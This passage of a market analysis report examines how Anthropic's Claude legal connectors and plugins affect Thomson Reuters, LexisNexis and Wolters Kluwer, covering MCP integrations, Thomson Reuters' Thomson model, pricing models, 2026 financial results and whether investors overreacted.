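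The same firms can best afford to build their own AI tools. Artificial Lawyer treated Freshfields, which develops tools with Google's software, as almost the only exception to the rule that firms buy from legal suppliers. Freshfields has since made a direct agreement with Anthropic too. The Law Gazette reports that the firm's chief innovation officer, Gil Perez, complained that legal AI suppliers usually don't reveal which models they use or how to adjust them. Among other firms, Kirkland & Ellis is committing $500 million to its own system, Cleary Gottlieb bought the AI company Springbok, and Cooley developed a tool called Vanilla, according to Activant.

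Perez's complaint was about AI products, not databases. A firm that builds its own assistant still needs court opinions and commentary to put into it, and a litigation firm will want a reliable citator. Such a firm could easily keep Westlaw without buying CoCounsel. Thomson Reuters would then keep the customer but lose some of the growth it expects from AI.

### A company's contracts team

A team that reviews supplier contracts all day needs Westlaw much less, because most of its questions concern the company's own preferred terms, which it can put in a playbook for Claude. The Law Gazette points out that Claude Cowork can write code for the user, so a team can adapt the tool without hiring a programmer.

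Tromans thinks in-house legal teams are also less attached to their suppliers than large law firms are. Large firms and legal technology companies developed together over decades, whereas many legal departments had poor experiences with early contract software. Much of these departments' work involves similar, fairly low-risk agreements, and colleagues elsewhere in the company may already use Claude. Jason Winmill, who advises legal teams on technology, told Bloomberg Government that most in-house lawyers wanted AI designed for particular areas of law, like the May plugins.

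The claim that customers will keep paying is weakest for contract tools. Rob Hales, a Morningstar analyst who believes Thomson Reuters has a wide moat, thinks the competition is in contracts and documents. He asked why a new AI company would "go after the hard stuff" when it could earn money from easier work. He also said no competitor was trying to replicate Westlaw or Lexis, but this understates the efforts of companies such as Filevine and Midpage.

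A contracts team may still need a practice guide for an unfamiliar type of deal, or a database when a new regulation changes its standard terms. If this happens only a few times a year, the company could ask its outside law firm instead of paying for a subscription. Thomson Reuters or LexisNexis would keep some of the revenue if the law firm looked up the answer in one of their products.

### A solo practitioner

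A lawyer who works alone faces fewer obstacles to switching than a large firm does. They usually have no elaborate document system to reconnect, no security committee and no large bundle to renegotiate. They also pay for the subscription themselves, so a cheaper product is more tempting.

Above the Law nevertheless expected the February plugin to make no difference to solo and small firms. Many of them trust products that a bar association endorses, and few have technical staff. They like practice management software, which tracks cases, clients and bills, because it does most of what they need as soon as they install it. In February, the plugin required a lawyer to write its playbook, so it was a poor fit for lawyers with no time to set it up.

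The difficulty of switching protects publishers only while Claude is awkward to use, and Anthropic can fix that more easily than it can write a treatise. A lawyer who mostly drafts wills and leases might find Claude with CourtListener sufficient, but one who often appears in court would still need a dependable citator and would risk more by cancelling a subscription.

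## Connecting publishers' data to Claude and who gets paid

A law firm that keeps its publisher's subscription can now use it from inside Claude. Since May 2026, lawyers who pay for CoCounsel Legal, Thomson Reuters' AI assistant, have been able to type a question in Claude and get an answer that CoCounsel researched in Westlaw. Thomson Reuters still collects its subscription fee, but the lawyer is working in Anthropic's product. In arguing that their content protects them, publishers assume that customers' money goes to the owner of the content and not to the maker of the assistant. Whether it does depends partly on how these connections work and partly on how much each company needs the other.

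### From a question in Claude to a cited answer

Most connectors now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024. With MCP, developers don't have to write a separate connection for every service, as PPC Land's *Thomson Reuters plugs Claude into CoCounsel Legal with MCP* explains. The owner of a database describes what its system can do, and any compatible assistant can read the description and send requests.

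Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal MCP Connector* gives Claude four tools, which start research, check its progress, fetch the report and ask a follow-up question. Suppose a lawyer wants to know how California courts have treated non-compete agreements for executives since 2020. The lawyer signs in to Thomson Reuters once through Claude's settings and types the question in plain English. Claude sends it to Thomson Reuters with California as the jurisdiction.

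The publisher's system then searches cases, statutes, regulations, secondary sources and Practical Law, and writes a report. A short report takes several minutes, and a long one often takes 20 minutes or more. Claude then fetches and displays the report, with links that open the cited sources in Westlaw. If the lawyer asks a follow-up question, such as how Texas law differs, Claude sends it to the same research session.

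To get Westlaw content through Claude, a lawyer needs a CoCounsel Legal subscription on which Thomson Reuters has enabled the connector. Anthropic makes its legal connectors available to all paying Claude customers, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Claude for Legal arrives, and the legal AI stack gets re-segmented overnight*. But a customer without the CoCounsel subscription gets nothing from Westlaw, so for now Thomson Reuters is still paid for its content.

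Claude also receives a finished report rather than searching Westlaw directly, and the licence restricts what the lawyer may do with that report outside the Claude session. The connector covers only American law, compares at most three jurisdictions at a time, and cannot draft documents or retrieve a particular case. Thomson Reuters sends lawyers to its own products for those jobs. It plans to add more of CoCounsel's features to the connector, which will make the connector more useful but give lawyers fewer reasons to leave Claude.

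### The releases of 12 May

The CoCounsel link was one of more than 20 connectors that Anthropic released on 12 May, together with 12 plugins. Anthropic's *法務業界向けの Claude*, the Japanese version of the announcement, lists connectors to contract software, deal rooms and systems for reviewing evidence. It also lists several legal research sources besides Thomson Reuters, including Midpage for case law, Trellis for state court records, and Legal Data Hunter, which has more than 31 million documents from over 160 jurisdictions.

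The plugins cover work such as commercial contracts, employment, privacy, intellectual property and litigation. Each starts with a short interview about the team's playbook, who approves what, how much risk the team accepts and how it likes documents written. With the February plugin, lawyers had to supply most of this information by editing files. Mark Pike, who leads Anthropic's legal product, had told customers not to use it "out of the box", according to ComplexDiscovery.

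Free Law Project launched its free CourtListener connector the same day. The connector supplies the documents, and Claude does the analysis. LawSites reports that Bob Ambrogi tested it by asking about the lawsuit between Thomson Reuters and ROSS, and Claude's answer drew partly on CourtListener and partly on other websites. When he asked for the five latest docket entries, Claude fetched them immediately.

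| Route | Where the lawyer works | What the customer needs | What does the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCounsel connector | Claude | Claude plan and CoCounsel Legal subscription | Thomson Reuters' system |
| CourtListener connector | Claude | Claude plan and free CourtListener account | Claude |
| Anthropic's plugins in Protégé | LexisNexis | Lexis+ with Protégé subscription | LexisNexis' system |

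The free CourtListener connector limits what Thomson Reuters can charge for its CoCounsel connector. Lawyers can get public opinions free through CourtListener, so the commentary, citator and research quality have to justify the price of a CoCounsel subscription. A lawyer with both connectors might also let Claude choose between them. If Claude tried CourtListener first, Thomson Reuters would get fewer requests even though its content had not become worse. There is no evidence that Claude does this, but Anthropic and the customer have more control over that choice than the publisher does.

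### LexisNexis and Wolters Kluwer

LexisNexis is not on Anthropic's list. Reports that LexisNexis has "integrated" Claude refer to Anthropic's legal plugins working inside LexisNexis' product, which doesn't let Claude users search the LexisNexis database.

In 2025, LexisNexis already offered customers Claude and OpenAI's models inside its own product. In February 2026, three weeks after the sell-off, it added Anthropic's legal plugin to Protégé and used its own content to support the answers. Legal IT Insider's *From market meltdown to strategic realignment* (2026) describes this as a way to defend the company's data business. On the same day, Harvey instead announced a connector that makes its own product available to Claude users. Its chief executive, Winston Weinberg, expected large companies to adopt Anthropic's products anyway and called the connector "another access point to Harvey".

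LexisNexis and Anthropic are on friendly terms. In March, LexisNexis' chief technology officer and Anthropic's general counsel co-wrote *The Power of Agentic AI for Legal Work* (Dickason and Bleich, 2026), an article promoting the February integration. On 13 May, LexisNexis (2026) announced that it was also adding Anthropic's suite of legal plugins. In the version for companies' legal departments, the suite is part of a collection of more than 50 skills, according to LexisNexis' *Lexis+ with Protégé is Now Purpose-Built AI*. LexisNexis could probably replace the suite without customers noticing much, but Anthropic can't replace the LexisNexis database.

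LexisNexis has built an MCP connector but had not released it to customers by late May. *What We Learned from Evaluating MCP-Based Workflows for Authoritative Legal AI* (Dickason, 2026) reports that the company compared language models alone, the same models with its connector, and Protégé. A connection fails the company's standard if the model adds citations or interpretations that LexisNexis did not supply, or if a reader might think the whole answer came from LexisNexis. The same question must also get much the same answer each time.

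The mixture of sources in Ambrogi's CourtListener trial shows that the first worry is realistic. Dickason denies that the policy is "a competitive posture", but the policy also keeps customers inside the product LexisNexis sells. He gives no scores for the three configurations. Publishing them would help outsiders judge the policy. It would also show how much LexisNexis content improves a general model, which most accuracy tests don't measure.

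LexisNexis content might still reach Claude through Harvey, which gets American case law from LexisNexis and has its own connector. That depends on whether the agreement between the two companies allows it.

Wolters Kluwer is also absent from Anthropic's list. It offers its Dutch content to AI users through its own workspace, Libra. Staying out of Claude is less risky for a publisher whose commentary is hard to replace, because a lawyer who needs the commentary will open another program to get it. The risk grows if lawyers get used to answers that are good enough without that commentary.

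### What a content licence can earn

A publisher can also license its material to AI companies for training, as Thomson Reuters does with news. trend.at's *Thomson Reuters steigert Umsatz und hebt Jahresziele an* (2026) reports that revenue at its Reuters division rose 12% in the third quarter of 2026 because of higher income from these licenses. This shows that AI companies will pay for text they want, but it is weak evidence of what legal content would sell for, because a news agency can license the same story to many buyers without creating a rival agency, while an AI company that trained on Practical Law might use it to build a competing product.

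A deal over printed books gives a rough idea of what legal content earns when another company sells it. On 1 October, Thomson Reuters sold 51% of its print business to accounts advised by the investment firm KKR for about $500 million. Thomson Reuters keeps the copyrights and editorial control, and the new joint venture has an exclusive licence to publish the material in print and as e-books. In return, the venture pays Thomson Reuters a royalty of 20% of its revenue from professional customers, as the company explained on its August earnings call (Thomson Reuters, 2026).

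The royalty is a poor guide to what Anthropic might pay, because print is a shrinking business with costs that an online database doesn't have, and because Thomson Reuters also got cash and kept 49% of the venture. But it shows that a content owner can hold exclusive rights and still receive much less than half of what the customer spends.

The CoCounsel connector does not use this arrangement because the customer buys the subscription directly from Thomson Reuters. A licence that let Anthropic include Westlaw in the price of Claude would be a much bigger concession, and Thomson Reuters has not announced one.

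### CoCounsel runs mostly on Claude

Thomson Reuters is also Anthropic's customer. On 12 May, Thomson Reuters (2026) announced that it had rebuilt the next version of CoCounsel Legal on the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building programs that plan a task, choose tools and adjust as they work. Existing customers got early access in June, with a wider launch planned for the end of August. CoCounsel can use several companies' models, but in August Thomson Reuters' chief technology officer, Joel Hron, said it still relied mostly on Claude, according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*.

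A lawyer's question to Claude may go through Anthropic's models twice. Claude passes the question to Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, CoCounsel may use Claude to do the research, and Claude then shows the result. Anthropic can earn money from the law firm's Claude plan and again from Thomson Reuters' use of the model. Thomson Reuters receives the CoCounsel subscription fee but has to pay for computing out of it.

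So far Thomson Reuters seems able to afford its growing model costs. Its finance chief, Gary Bischoping, told analysts in August that the higher prices of its AI products were "comfortably covering" the increase, according to Thomson Reuters. But its supplier, Anthropic, also sells a competing assistant, which LawNext describes as an increasingly common arrangement. Anthropic could raise the price of its models, or improve its own plugins enough that customers saw less reason to buy CoCounsel.

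Anthropic also has something to lose. Thomson Reuters says a million professionals, including those in tax and audit, use CoCounsel, and it could move their work to another company's models. Anthropic would also lose its only connection to Westlaw and KeyCite. For now, each company probably earns more by working with the other than it would by leaving.

### The Thomson model

On 24 August, Thomson Reuters launched its own language model, Thomson. The company put the cost at $40 million for staff and computing (Thomson Reuters, 2026), or about two days of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. The spending covered two years, and the final training run cost $450,000, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026).

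Thomson Reuters compares its $40 million with the billions that leading AI developers spend, but those developers build their models from scratch. Thomson Reuters started from Qwen 3.5, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba lets others download and modify. The $40 million excludes both what Alibaba spent on Qwen and the decades of editing behind Westlaw. The launch announcement mentioned only an "open-source foundation", and Hron named Qwen in an interview with Business Insider.

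A team from Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London first adjusted Qwen to reduce political and other biases, producing a version called Snowdon. Thomson Reuters then trained Snowdon on less than 10% of its content, selected from Westlaw, Practical Law, its tax service Checkpoint and Reuters. According to Kardos-Nyheim (2026), in *How we built Thomson*, practising lawyers spent months writing marking schemes for hard research questions, where a good answer might need fifteen points and a plausible one might contain nine. Lawyers also spent thousands of hours choosing between the model's answers. In the last stage, the model practised using the company's research tools.

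Kardos-Nyheim, who founded the startup that Thomson Reuters bought to develop the Thomson model, reports that it scored 0.83 for factuality, the share of its claims that the cited source supported. Two leading general models scored 0.65 and 0.68. But Thomson searched Westlaw and Practical Law while the others had only the open web, so the gap could come entirely from the sources.

LawNext describes a fairer comparison, in which Thomson Reuters tested its own model, Thomson, against GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, first with the web and then with Thomson Reuters' content. Thomson did not lead with the web alone, but it beat both of the others when all three had that content. The company concludes that training a model on its content produces gains that access alone does not. If so, Thomson Reuters can get more out of its content than Anthropic could through a connector, which would considerably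 strengthen the publisher's position.

The test doesn't quite establish that. Unlike the other two models, Thomson had been trained with the company's research tools, so it may have been better at using them. Thomson Reuters also ran the test itself, and neither of the other models was the strongest available in August, when Claude Opus 5 led Vals AI's research ranking. There is little outside evidence. Jonathan Choi, a law professor, tried difficult questions from his corporate tax class on Thomson, ChatGPT and Claude, and found that all three answered correctly. He preferred Thomson's answers, partly for their links to treatises. Thomson Reuters published his comments in its announcement.

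Thomson Reuters first used Thomson for Tabular Analysis, a CoCounsel feature that extracts the same information from large numbers of documents. These are mostly customers' own files and the work needs little from Westlaw, so the model's low running cost matters more there than its legal training. Thomson Reuters no longer has to pay Anthropic for tasks that Thomson can do well enough, and Steve Hasker, the chief executive, told analysts that the model gave the company healthy "leverage with suppliers".

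Hron compared using other companies' models to renting a house, and owning a model to building equity. But Thomson Reuters builds its own model on Qwen, which Alibaba makes. The Next Web reports that Alibaba has said it wants to charge its biggest users, and that Senator Tom Cotton has raised security concerns about American companies' use of Chinese models. Some law firms may share those concerns. Hron says the company isn't tied to Qwen, and it has already changed its starting model about half a dozen times.

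The company also hopes to sell Thomson directly to large law firms, which could run it on their own systems and train it further on their own documents. Hasker told analysts in August that he hoped to have an announcement or two over the next couple of earnings calls. In its results of 3 November, Thomson Reuters (2026) named no buyer and said only that discussions with customers "continue" and that it remained optimistic. Anyone may study a smaller version of the model, but its licence forbids commercial use.

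Harvey released its own legal model, Tenet, the day before Thomson came out. Harvey built Tenet from Kimi K3, a model made by another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. A startup without a publisher's library can evidently build a legal model too, so having its own model protects Thomson Reuters only if the company's content makes that model better.

### Who controls the screen

Hron argues that legal work will increasingly begin in general tools but will end in professional systems. A lawyer might explore an idea in Claude but would turn to CoCounsel before signing the result. ComplexDiscovery quotes him telling Artificial Lawyer that the "control point isn't where work starts" but whether the output is accurate and defensible. He gives the law firm Freshfields as an example. LawSites points out that the argument conveniently makes Thomson Reuters' products the indispensable last step, though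 it grants that fabricated citations are a real problem.

OC&C's *The Anthropic Impact and Market Reaction* (2026) argues the opposite. The consultancy asks readers to imagine a law firm whose AI agent reviews contracts using the firm's files and an outside database. The lawyer sees only the agent's output. Even if the agent can't work without the database, the lawyer no longer thinks of the database as the product, and its owner becomes a background supplier. OC&C calls the danger "loss of control over the execution layer where economic power sits".

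Hron describes what a careful lawyer needs, while OC&C describes who has the power to set prices. A supplier of an essential component can still earn little if several others make it too. The publisher's position is safe only if its answers are essential and the lawyer can't get equally good ones from Midpage or CourtListener. OC&C proposes a similar test, which is whether an agent would be more likely to make an important mistake without the information.

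The May connector partly fits Hron's account, because CoCounsel does the research and a lawyer who checks the citations finishes in Westlaw. But the lawyer receives the report in Claude, asks follow-up questions there, and may well write the memo there too. A lawyer who trusts the report and doesn't click the links never sees a Thomson Reuters page. When they announced the connector, neither company gave figures for how often CoCounsel users start in Claude or how often they then open Westlaw. Those figures would help test Hron's account.

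Anthropic is also acquiring information that makes customers stay. The setup interviews give Claude a team's preferred terms, approval rules and writing style, and ComplexDiscovery expects this to make customers more dependent on Claude. But these are written instructions, so a team could probably reuse many of them with another assistant. Because MCP is an open standard, Thomson Reuters can also connect CoCounsel to Claude's competitors, just as CourtListener already connects to ChatGPT. Competition among databases improves Anthropic's bargaining position, and competition among assistants would do the same for publishers.

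Refusing to connect may become riskier for publishers. Kevin O'Keefe, who runs the legal blogging company LexBlog, thinks legal technology companies and their customers may soon need a link to Claude (*An MCP Connection to Claude May Soon Be a Necessity*, 2026). LexisNexis is betting that its customers will keep using its own product. If many of them ask for a connector, it may have to either accept the mixed answers that Dickason objects to or risk losing those customers to Thomson Reuters.

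### Charging for seats or questions

Even a publisher that keeps all its customers can lose revenue if AI agents do the customers' searching. Suppose a law firm pays for 100 seats at $300 each a month, which earns the publisher $30,000 a month. If agents take over most of the searching, the firm may decide that 40 seats are enough, and monthly revenue falls to $12,000. To get back to $30,000, the publisher would have to raise the price per seat from $300 to $750.

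The publisher could charge per question instead. If the firm's lawyers and agents ask 1,500 questions a month, a charge of $12 each would bring in the missing $18,000. But at the $6.76 per question that Claude Opus 5 cost in Vals AI's August test, the answers would cost the publisher $10,140 to produce. Its revenue would return to $30,000, with a much smaller profit. This is one reason a cheap model like Thomson could matter to Thomson Reuters even if nobody outside the company buys it.

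Thomson Reuters says it doesn't currently charge per user. In August, Hasker told analysts that the company was considering charging by use and preparing its systems to support this as soon as the new year. The company says some customers are open to the idea.

Charging by the question could increase revenue, because an agent may run far more searches than a person would. It also lets the customer decide for each question whether the publisher's answer is worth paying for. If the firm in the example sent 1,000 of its 1,500 questions to CourtListener, the publisher would earn $6,000 from the other 500 and $18,000 in all. To make up the difference, the publisher would have to charge $36 for each remaining answer, and the firm would pay that only if it believed those answers were much better than the free ones.

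## Publishers' sales and profits since February 2026

Legal sales at Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis have grown at least as fast since the February sell-off as before it, and Wolters Kluwer as a whole has grown about as fast as in 2025. These results rule out a sudden loss of customers, but they are weaker evidence against a gradual one, because most lawyers buy research by subscription and a publisher can raise prices while customers use the product less.

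### Thomson Reuters

Organic revenue growth in the Thomson Reuters legal segment has stayed at 9% or 10% all year. This measure excludes the effects of acquisitions, disposals and exchange rates. The table combines the second-quarter release from Thomson Reuters (2026) with the company's later results. First-quarter revenues are the six-month totals minus second-quarter revenues.

| Quarter of 2026 | Legal revenue | Same quarter of 2025 | Organic growth |
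|---|---|---|---|
| First | $756 million | $688 million | 9% |
| Second | $772 million | $704 million | 10% |
| Third | $788 million | $721 million | 9% |

Rounding the percentages makes the third-quarter slowdown look larger than it was, since revenue was $67 million or $68 million higher than a year earlier in every quarter. The finance chief, Gary Bischoping, had also warned in August that government sales would grow more slowly because some one-off purchases would not recur. Government sales grew 1% in the first quarter and 5% in the second. Thomson Reuters told analysts on the August call that sales to the segment's other customers, mainly law firms, grew 11% in both quarters, up from 9% in the second half of 2025.

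Bischoping said growth was "at or near record" rates among large, mid-sized and small law firms. Small firms can leave a publisher most easily, so growth among them is some of the best evidence that customers have kept paying, although he gave no separate figure for small firms.

Companies' legal departments mostly buy from a different Thomson Reuters segment, Corporates, which grew 9%, 10% and 10%. Thomson Reuters attributes the growth partly to Westlaw and CoCounsel, but the segment also sells tax and electronic invoicing software. Its growth therefore can't show whether contracts teams, the customers most likely to find Claude sufficient, are buying less.

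Thomson Reuters reported an adjusted EBITDA margin of 35.5% in the third quarter, little changed from 35.8% a year earlier. EBITDA is profit before interest, tax and the gradual write-off of equipment, software and acquisitions. The adjusted figure also excludes certain unusual items, but not severance pay. In August the company expected to spend $19 million on severance in the third quarter, or about 1% of revenue. That would more than account for the fall in margin, unless the company had similar costs in 2025.

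The legal segment's margin was about half a percentage point lower in the first quarter than a year earlier. In the second quarter it was 48.1%, the same as a year earlier. Costs were therefore growing about as fast as sales, possibly in part because of computing for AI products.

Net profit fell much further, from $423 million to $339 million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Thomson Reuters reports Q3 profit down, revenue up* (2026). The 2025 quarter included a gain from selling the company's last shares in Elite, a former subsidiary, so the fall has little to do with competition from AI.

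### The sale of the print business

On 3 November, Thomson Reuters forecast organic growth of 8.5% to 9% for 2026, up from about 8% in August. The new forecast leaves out the print business, now called Westbridge Print, 51% of which the company sold on 1 October. The two forecasts are therefore not directly comparable, though trend.at reported the change as an increase in the company's target.

Removing a shrinking business raises a company's growth rate. Print brought in about 6% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2025, and its sales fell 4% over the following year. If the rest of the company grew by 8.7%, the whole company would grow by 7.9%. Removing print would raise that rate to 8.7% without any additional sales. Bischoping had told analysts that the sale of the print business would add 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points to organic growth. Adding that to the August forecast gives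 8.6% to 8.7%, which is within the November range.

The forecast for the three main segments, which sell to legal, corporate and tax customers, is a better guide to demand because it never included print. In May, Thomson Reuters (2026) kept its forecasts for the year unchanged. In August, after a better first half than it expected, it raised the forecast for these segments from about 9.5% to between 9.5% and 10%. It kept that range in November.

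The company reported third-quarter growth of 10%, above its forecast of about 8% with print, or nearly 9% without it. Much of the improvement came from the Reuters news agency, where growth rose from 4% to 12% as AI companies paid more to train on its stories. If Reuters had grown by 4% again, the company's growth would have been about one percentage point lower.

The forecast for the company's margin fell in November from about 40% to about 39%. Print's margin was slightly below the company average, so removing it should have raised the figure. The forecast probably fell because the remaining businesses now have to cover overheads that print used to share. Bischoping expected print royalties and payments for temporary services to offset most of these costs, but only after the sale closed. The margin forecast for the three main segments did not change, so the lower figure is not a sign of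 trouble in legal research.

### RELX and LexisNexis

LexisNexis grew 9% in 2025 and 10% in the first half of 2026, the fastest rate in its history, according to Legal IT Insider's *LexisNexis posts fastest growth in its history, powered by AI products* (2026). In October, Koopman's *Relx defies AI disruption fears as growth holds firm* (2026) reported that growth was still 10% over the first nine months of the year, compared with 9% in the same months of 2025 (RTTNews, *RELX reaffirms FY outlook*, 2025).

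These are underlying growth rates, which RELX defines as excluding currency movements, some acquisitions and disposals, and print. A weaker dollar helped limit the rise in half-year revenue in pounds to less than 7%, from £900 million to £959 million. Adjusted operating profit rose 13% on the underlying measure, to £208 million. The margin for the whole of RELX rose from 34.8% to 35.5% (RELX, 2026).

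RELX expects "continued strong" legal growth for the full year. Its finance chief, Nick Luff, said on the July call that the company calls any growth rate of 6% or more strong (RELX, *Half Year Results 2026*, transcript, 2026). Growth at LexisNexis could therefore fall from 10% to 6% without RELX having to change its forecast.

The most quoted figure from July is Sean Fitzpatrick's statement to Legal IT Insider that 90% of new business at LexisNexis, which he runs, came from AI products. RELX's chief executive, Erik Engstrom, said more precisely on the call that the AI-enabled platform accounted for about 90% of the value of new sales.

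That percentage describes the mix of products LexisNexis is selling, so it could rise while total new sales fell. Suppose a publisher's new sales fall from £100 million one year to £60 million the next, while the share from AI products rises from 50% to 90%. Sales of AI products would rise only from £50 million to £54 million. Engstrom told analysts that new sales are a small part of revenue and might not be a big indicator of growth over the next 12 months.

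The share also depends on how LexisNexis packages its products, because the AI assistant comes with the research database and a purchase by a firm that mainly wants the court opinions still counts as an AI sale. Readers can't tell from the 90% figure whether customers are paying for the content, the AI or both.

Existing customers bring in most of the revenue, and Engstrom said about three-quarters of the value of their renewals now comes from Lexis+ with Protégé, the package that includes the assistant. Most customers who renew are evidently willing to take the newer product. Global Legal Post's *LexisNexis posts 10% H1 revenue jump as AI drives growth* reports that LexisNexis credits its growth mainly to this package.

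Growth from upgrades may not last. Adam Berlin of Goldman Sachs told Engstrom he had thought the move to Protégé was a one-off benefit. If upgrading raised a customer's bill by 30% and a quarter of customers upgraded each year, the upgrades alone would add 7.5% of the original revenue each year for four years, then nothing. Engstrom replied that the upgrade was a starting point, like the earlier move from print to online databases, which later let the company sell analytics. When Berlin asked for an example, Luff named Lex Machina, a tool that uses past cases to help lawyers judge whether to take a new one. He didn't say how much extra customers were paying for it.

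Products with generative AI made up 32% of the annual value of Thomson Reuters' contracts at the end of June, up from 30% three months earlier. This figure is not directly comparable with LexisNexis's 90%, because it covers all existing contracts, including those for tax software, rather than only new sales.

### Wolters Kluwer

Wolters Kluwer's legal and regulatory division grew 6% in the first nine months of 2025, according to Investing.com's *Wolters Kluwer stock rises after reporting improved revenue growth*. In February 2026, Wolters Kluwer reported that the whole group also grew 6% in 2025, with revenue of €6.1 billion. The group grew 5% in the first quarter of 2026. On 4 November, Wolters Kluwer (2026) reported 6% growth for the first nine months of 2026 and kept its forecast for the year.

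The legal division brings in only about a sixth of group revenue. If its growth fell from 6% to zero, group growth would fall by one percentage point, and stronger growth in other divisions could easily mask that.

Print accounts for much of Wolters Kluwer's slower growth in the first quarter. It reduced the group's growth by 1.3 percentage points, compared with half a point in 2025, while recurring revenue kept growing at 7%, according to Wolters Kluwer (2026). Wolters Kluwer includes print in its organic growth, whereas RELX leaves it out and Thomson Reuters always reported it separately from legal. This partly explains the gap between 6% growth at Wolters Kluwer and 10% at LexisNexis.

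Leaving print out can also overstate online growth, because a customer who replaces books with the online version counts as a new online sale but not as a lost print sale. The effect must be small at Thomson Reuters, where print revenue fell by $7 million in the first half of 2026 while legal revenue rose by $136 million.

### Whether customers will keep paying

So far, the results support the claim that customers will keep paying. Matt Dorset, an analyst at the wealth manager Quilter Cheviot, said that faster growth at LexisNexis "goes some way to pushback on AI fears", in Quilter's *Relx brushes off 'SaaSpocalypse' with good first half as derating looks overdone* (2026). But Koopman wrote that the longer-term threat from AI rivals had yet to be tested.

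The main reason for caution is that most revenue comes from subscriptions, so a customer who decided in February to leave may still be paying. Recurring revenue made up 97% of sales in Thomson Reuters' legal segment in the second quarter, and Engstrom put subscriptions at 85% of LexisNexis's revenue.

Suppose that 24% of a publisher's customers leave when their three-year contracts expire, as in the earlier example, and that Claude raised this share to 36% immediately after the sell-off. With a third of contracts expiring each year, the publisher would lose an extra 4% of its revenue over 12 months. By the middle of the third quarter, it would have lost only about 2%, reducing its growth from 9% to 7%. Raising prices by two points more than usual would bring growth back to 9%.

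Price increases can also hide falling use. If a law firm accepts an 8% price increase but runs 30% fewer searches, the publisher's revenue from the firm still rises 8%. The publisher's accounts don't show the drop in use before the next renewal. The growth rates of 9% or 10% combine price increases, new customers and extra products, so investors can't tell how much comes from each.

New AI products may also replace older ones. If a firm cancels a publisher's $30,000 drafting tool and buys the same publisher's $35,000 AI assistant, the publisher's AI sales rise by $35,000 but its total revenue rises by only $5,000. Organic growth in total revenue already accounts for such replacement, so it measures demand better than AI sales alone.

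Nobody knows how fast the publishers would have grown without competition from AI companies. Will Packer of BNP Paribas said on the July call that the startups Harvey and Legora together had more than $400 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of their current subscriptions. Legal IT Insider estimated that LexisNexis was adding about $156 million a year. Some of the startups' revenue might have gone to the publishers instead, and some comes from customers who would not otherwise have bought such tools.

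Engstrom thinks the startups are mostly in a different market. He put the US legal information market at roughly $5 billion a year and legal software at $25 billion, and said many people expected the software market to reach $75 billion to $100 billion within ten years. RELX does not expect to lead that larger market. If Engstrom is right, the publishers could keep their research customers and still miss most of the new spending on legal technology.

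A publisher can also defend its business by buying a competitor, as RELX proposed to do in April with the French company Doctrine. Luff told analysts that Doctrine had a "very valuable content set". The purchase price would not reduce RELX's underlying growth or adjusted operating profit, so neither figure reflects the full cost of defending the business.

### Who keeps the money

RELX gave the best evidence so far that a publisher can keep most of what customers pay for its AI products. Luff said tokens made up less than 1% of the group's total costs. Those costs were about £3.1 billion in the first half, so RELX spent less than about £31 million on tokens. Even if LexisNexis had used all the tokens, they would have cost about 3% of LexisNexis's revenue.

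That share is likely to change. LexisNexis charges a fixed subscription, so when lawyers ask more questions, its costs go up but its revenue doesn't. Engstrom said that use was growing faster than the number of users. Asked about this, Luff said that the company's software chooses a suitable model for each step and that the company has already processed its content to reduce the number of tokens needed. Falling token prices would also lower its costs.

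Thomson Reuters emphasizes its EBITDA margin, which excludes a large AI-related cost, the amortization of software the company developed itself. It expects this cost to rise from $626 million in 2025 to between $680 million and $690 million in 2026, an increase of 9% to 10%, about as fast as sales in its main segments. Wolters Kluwer also plans to raise product development spending to 12% to 13% of revenue, according to Quartr's *Wolters Kluwer (WKL) H1 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

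Job cuts can offset such costs. Thomson Reuters expects job cuts and automation to save about $40 million in the fourth quarter, or roughly 2% of a quarter's revenue, so a higher margin wouldn't necessarily mean that its AI products had become more profitable. RELX's profit may also be raised by money from Anthropic's copyright settlement with publishers. When Christophe Cherblanc of Bernstein asked about RELX's share, Luff declined to discuss it but said that RELX records any money from a legal settlement as a reduction in costs.

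The publishers' accounts also leave out what their customers pay Anthropic. If a law firm renews Westlaw for $100,000 and starts spending $200,000 a year on Claude, Thomson Reuters' accounts include only the $100,000. A publisher's margin is the share of its own revenue that it keeps, so margins alone can't test the claim that the money goes to the owner of the content, which is about the customer's whole budget.

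### Figures that would give earlier warning

The most useful figure would be the share of expiring legal contracts, by value, that customers renew, published each quarter. In the example with three-year contracts, this renewal rate falls immediately from 76% to 64%, while revenue growth falls by only two percentage points in the first months.

New contracts could become shorter even sooner. A firm that is unsure whether it will need Westlaw in three years may renew for only one, which would leave this year's revenue unchanged.

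Publishers could also report the monetary value of new legal sales, separating upgrades from new customers and breaking out small firms and companies' legal departments. Usage figures would help if they counted people's questions separately from AI agents' searches, which can increase a database's recorded use even while lawyers visit it less. To judge who keeps the money, investors would need to know how much the legal business alone spends on AI models.

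Without such figures, investors have to wait for the old contracts to run out. Three-year contracts signed just before the sell-off will not expire until early 2029.

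## Whether the market overreacted

RELX's fall on 3 February is the easiest of the three to call an overreaction, because the company lost more market value than its entire legal business was estimated to be worth. Thomson Reuters' fall is harder to judge, because a modest cut in investors' expectations of long-term growth could explain it.

A market overreacts when a price falls by more than the news justifies, given what investors could know at the time. Growing sales don't prove an overreaction, because a company growing by 9% a year can still be worth less than it was when investors expected 10%. A recovery in the share price doesn't prove one either, because it may be a response to later news. For example, if investors learn of a 30% chance that a rival will halve a company's value, the shares should fall 15%. If the rival then fails, the shares should recover, but the 15% fall was reasonable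 when it happened.

### Morningstar's case

Analysts at the investment research firm Morningstar kept their fair values (estimates of what the shares are worth) for all three companies, so in their view the news justified no fall in the share prices. They also kept their "wide moat" ratings, because the plugin did no legal research, which is what protects Thomson Reuters and RELX. They saw a risk that companies would do more legal work themselves and so buy fewer of the publishers' new AI assistants, but they didn't think the threat was clear enough to change their estimates.

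The analysts were surprised partly because the shares had already been falling since the summer of 2025 over fears about AI. They reasoned that another fall this large meant investors had still been counting on AI to increase legal sales substantially, which "doesn't make sense". Yet Morningstar's own fair values assumed that generative AI would help the publishers' legal businesses grow. An investor who assumed the same had growth expectations to lower when Anthropic entered the market.

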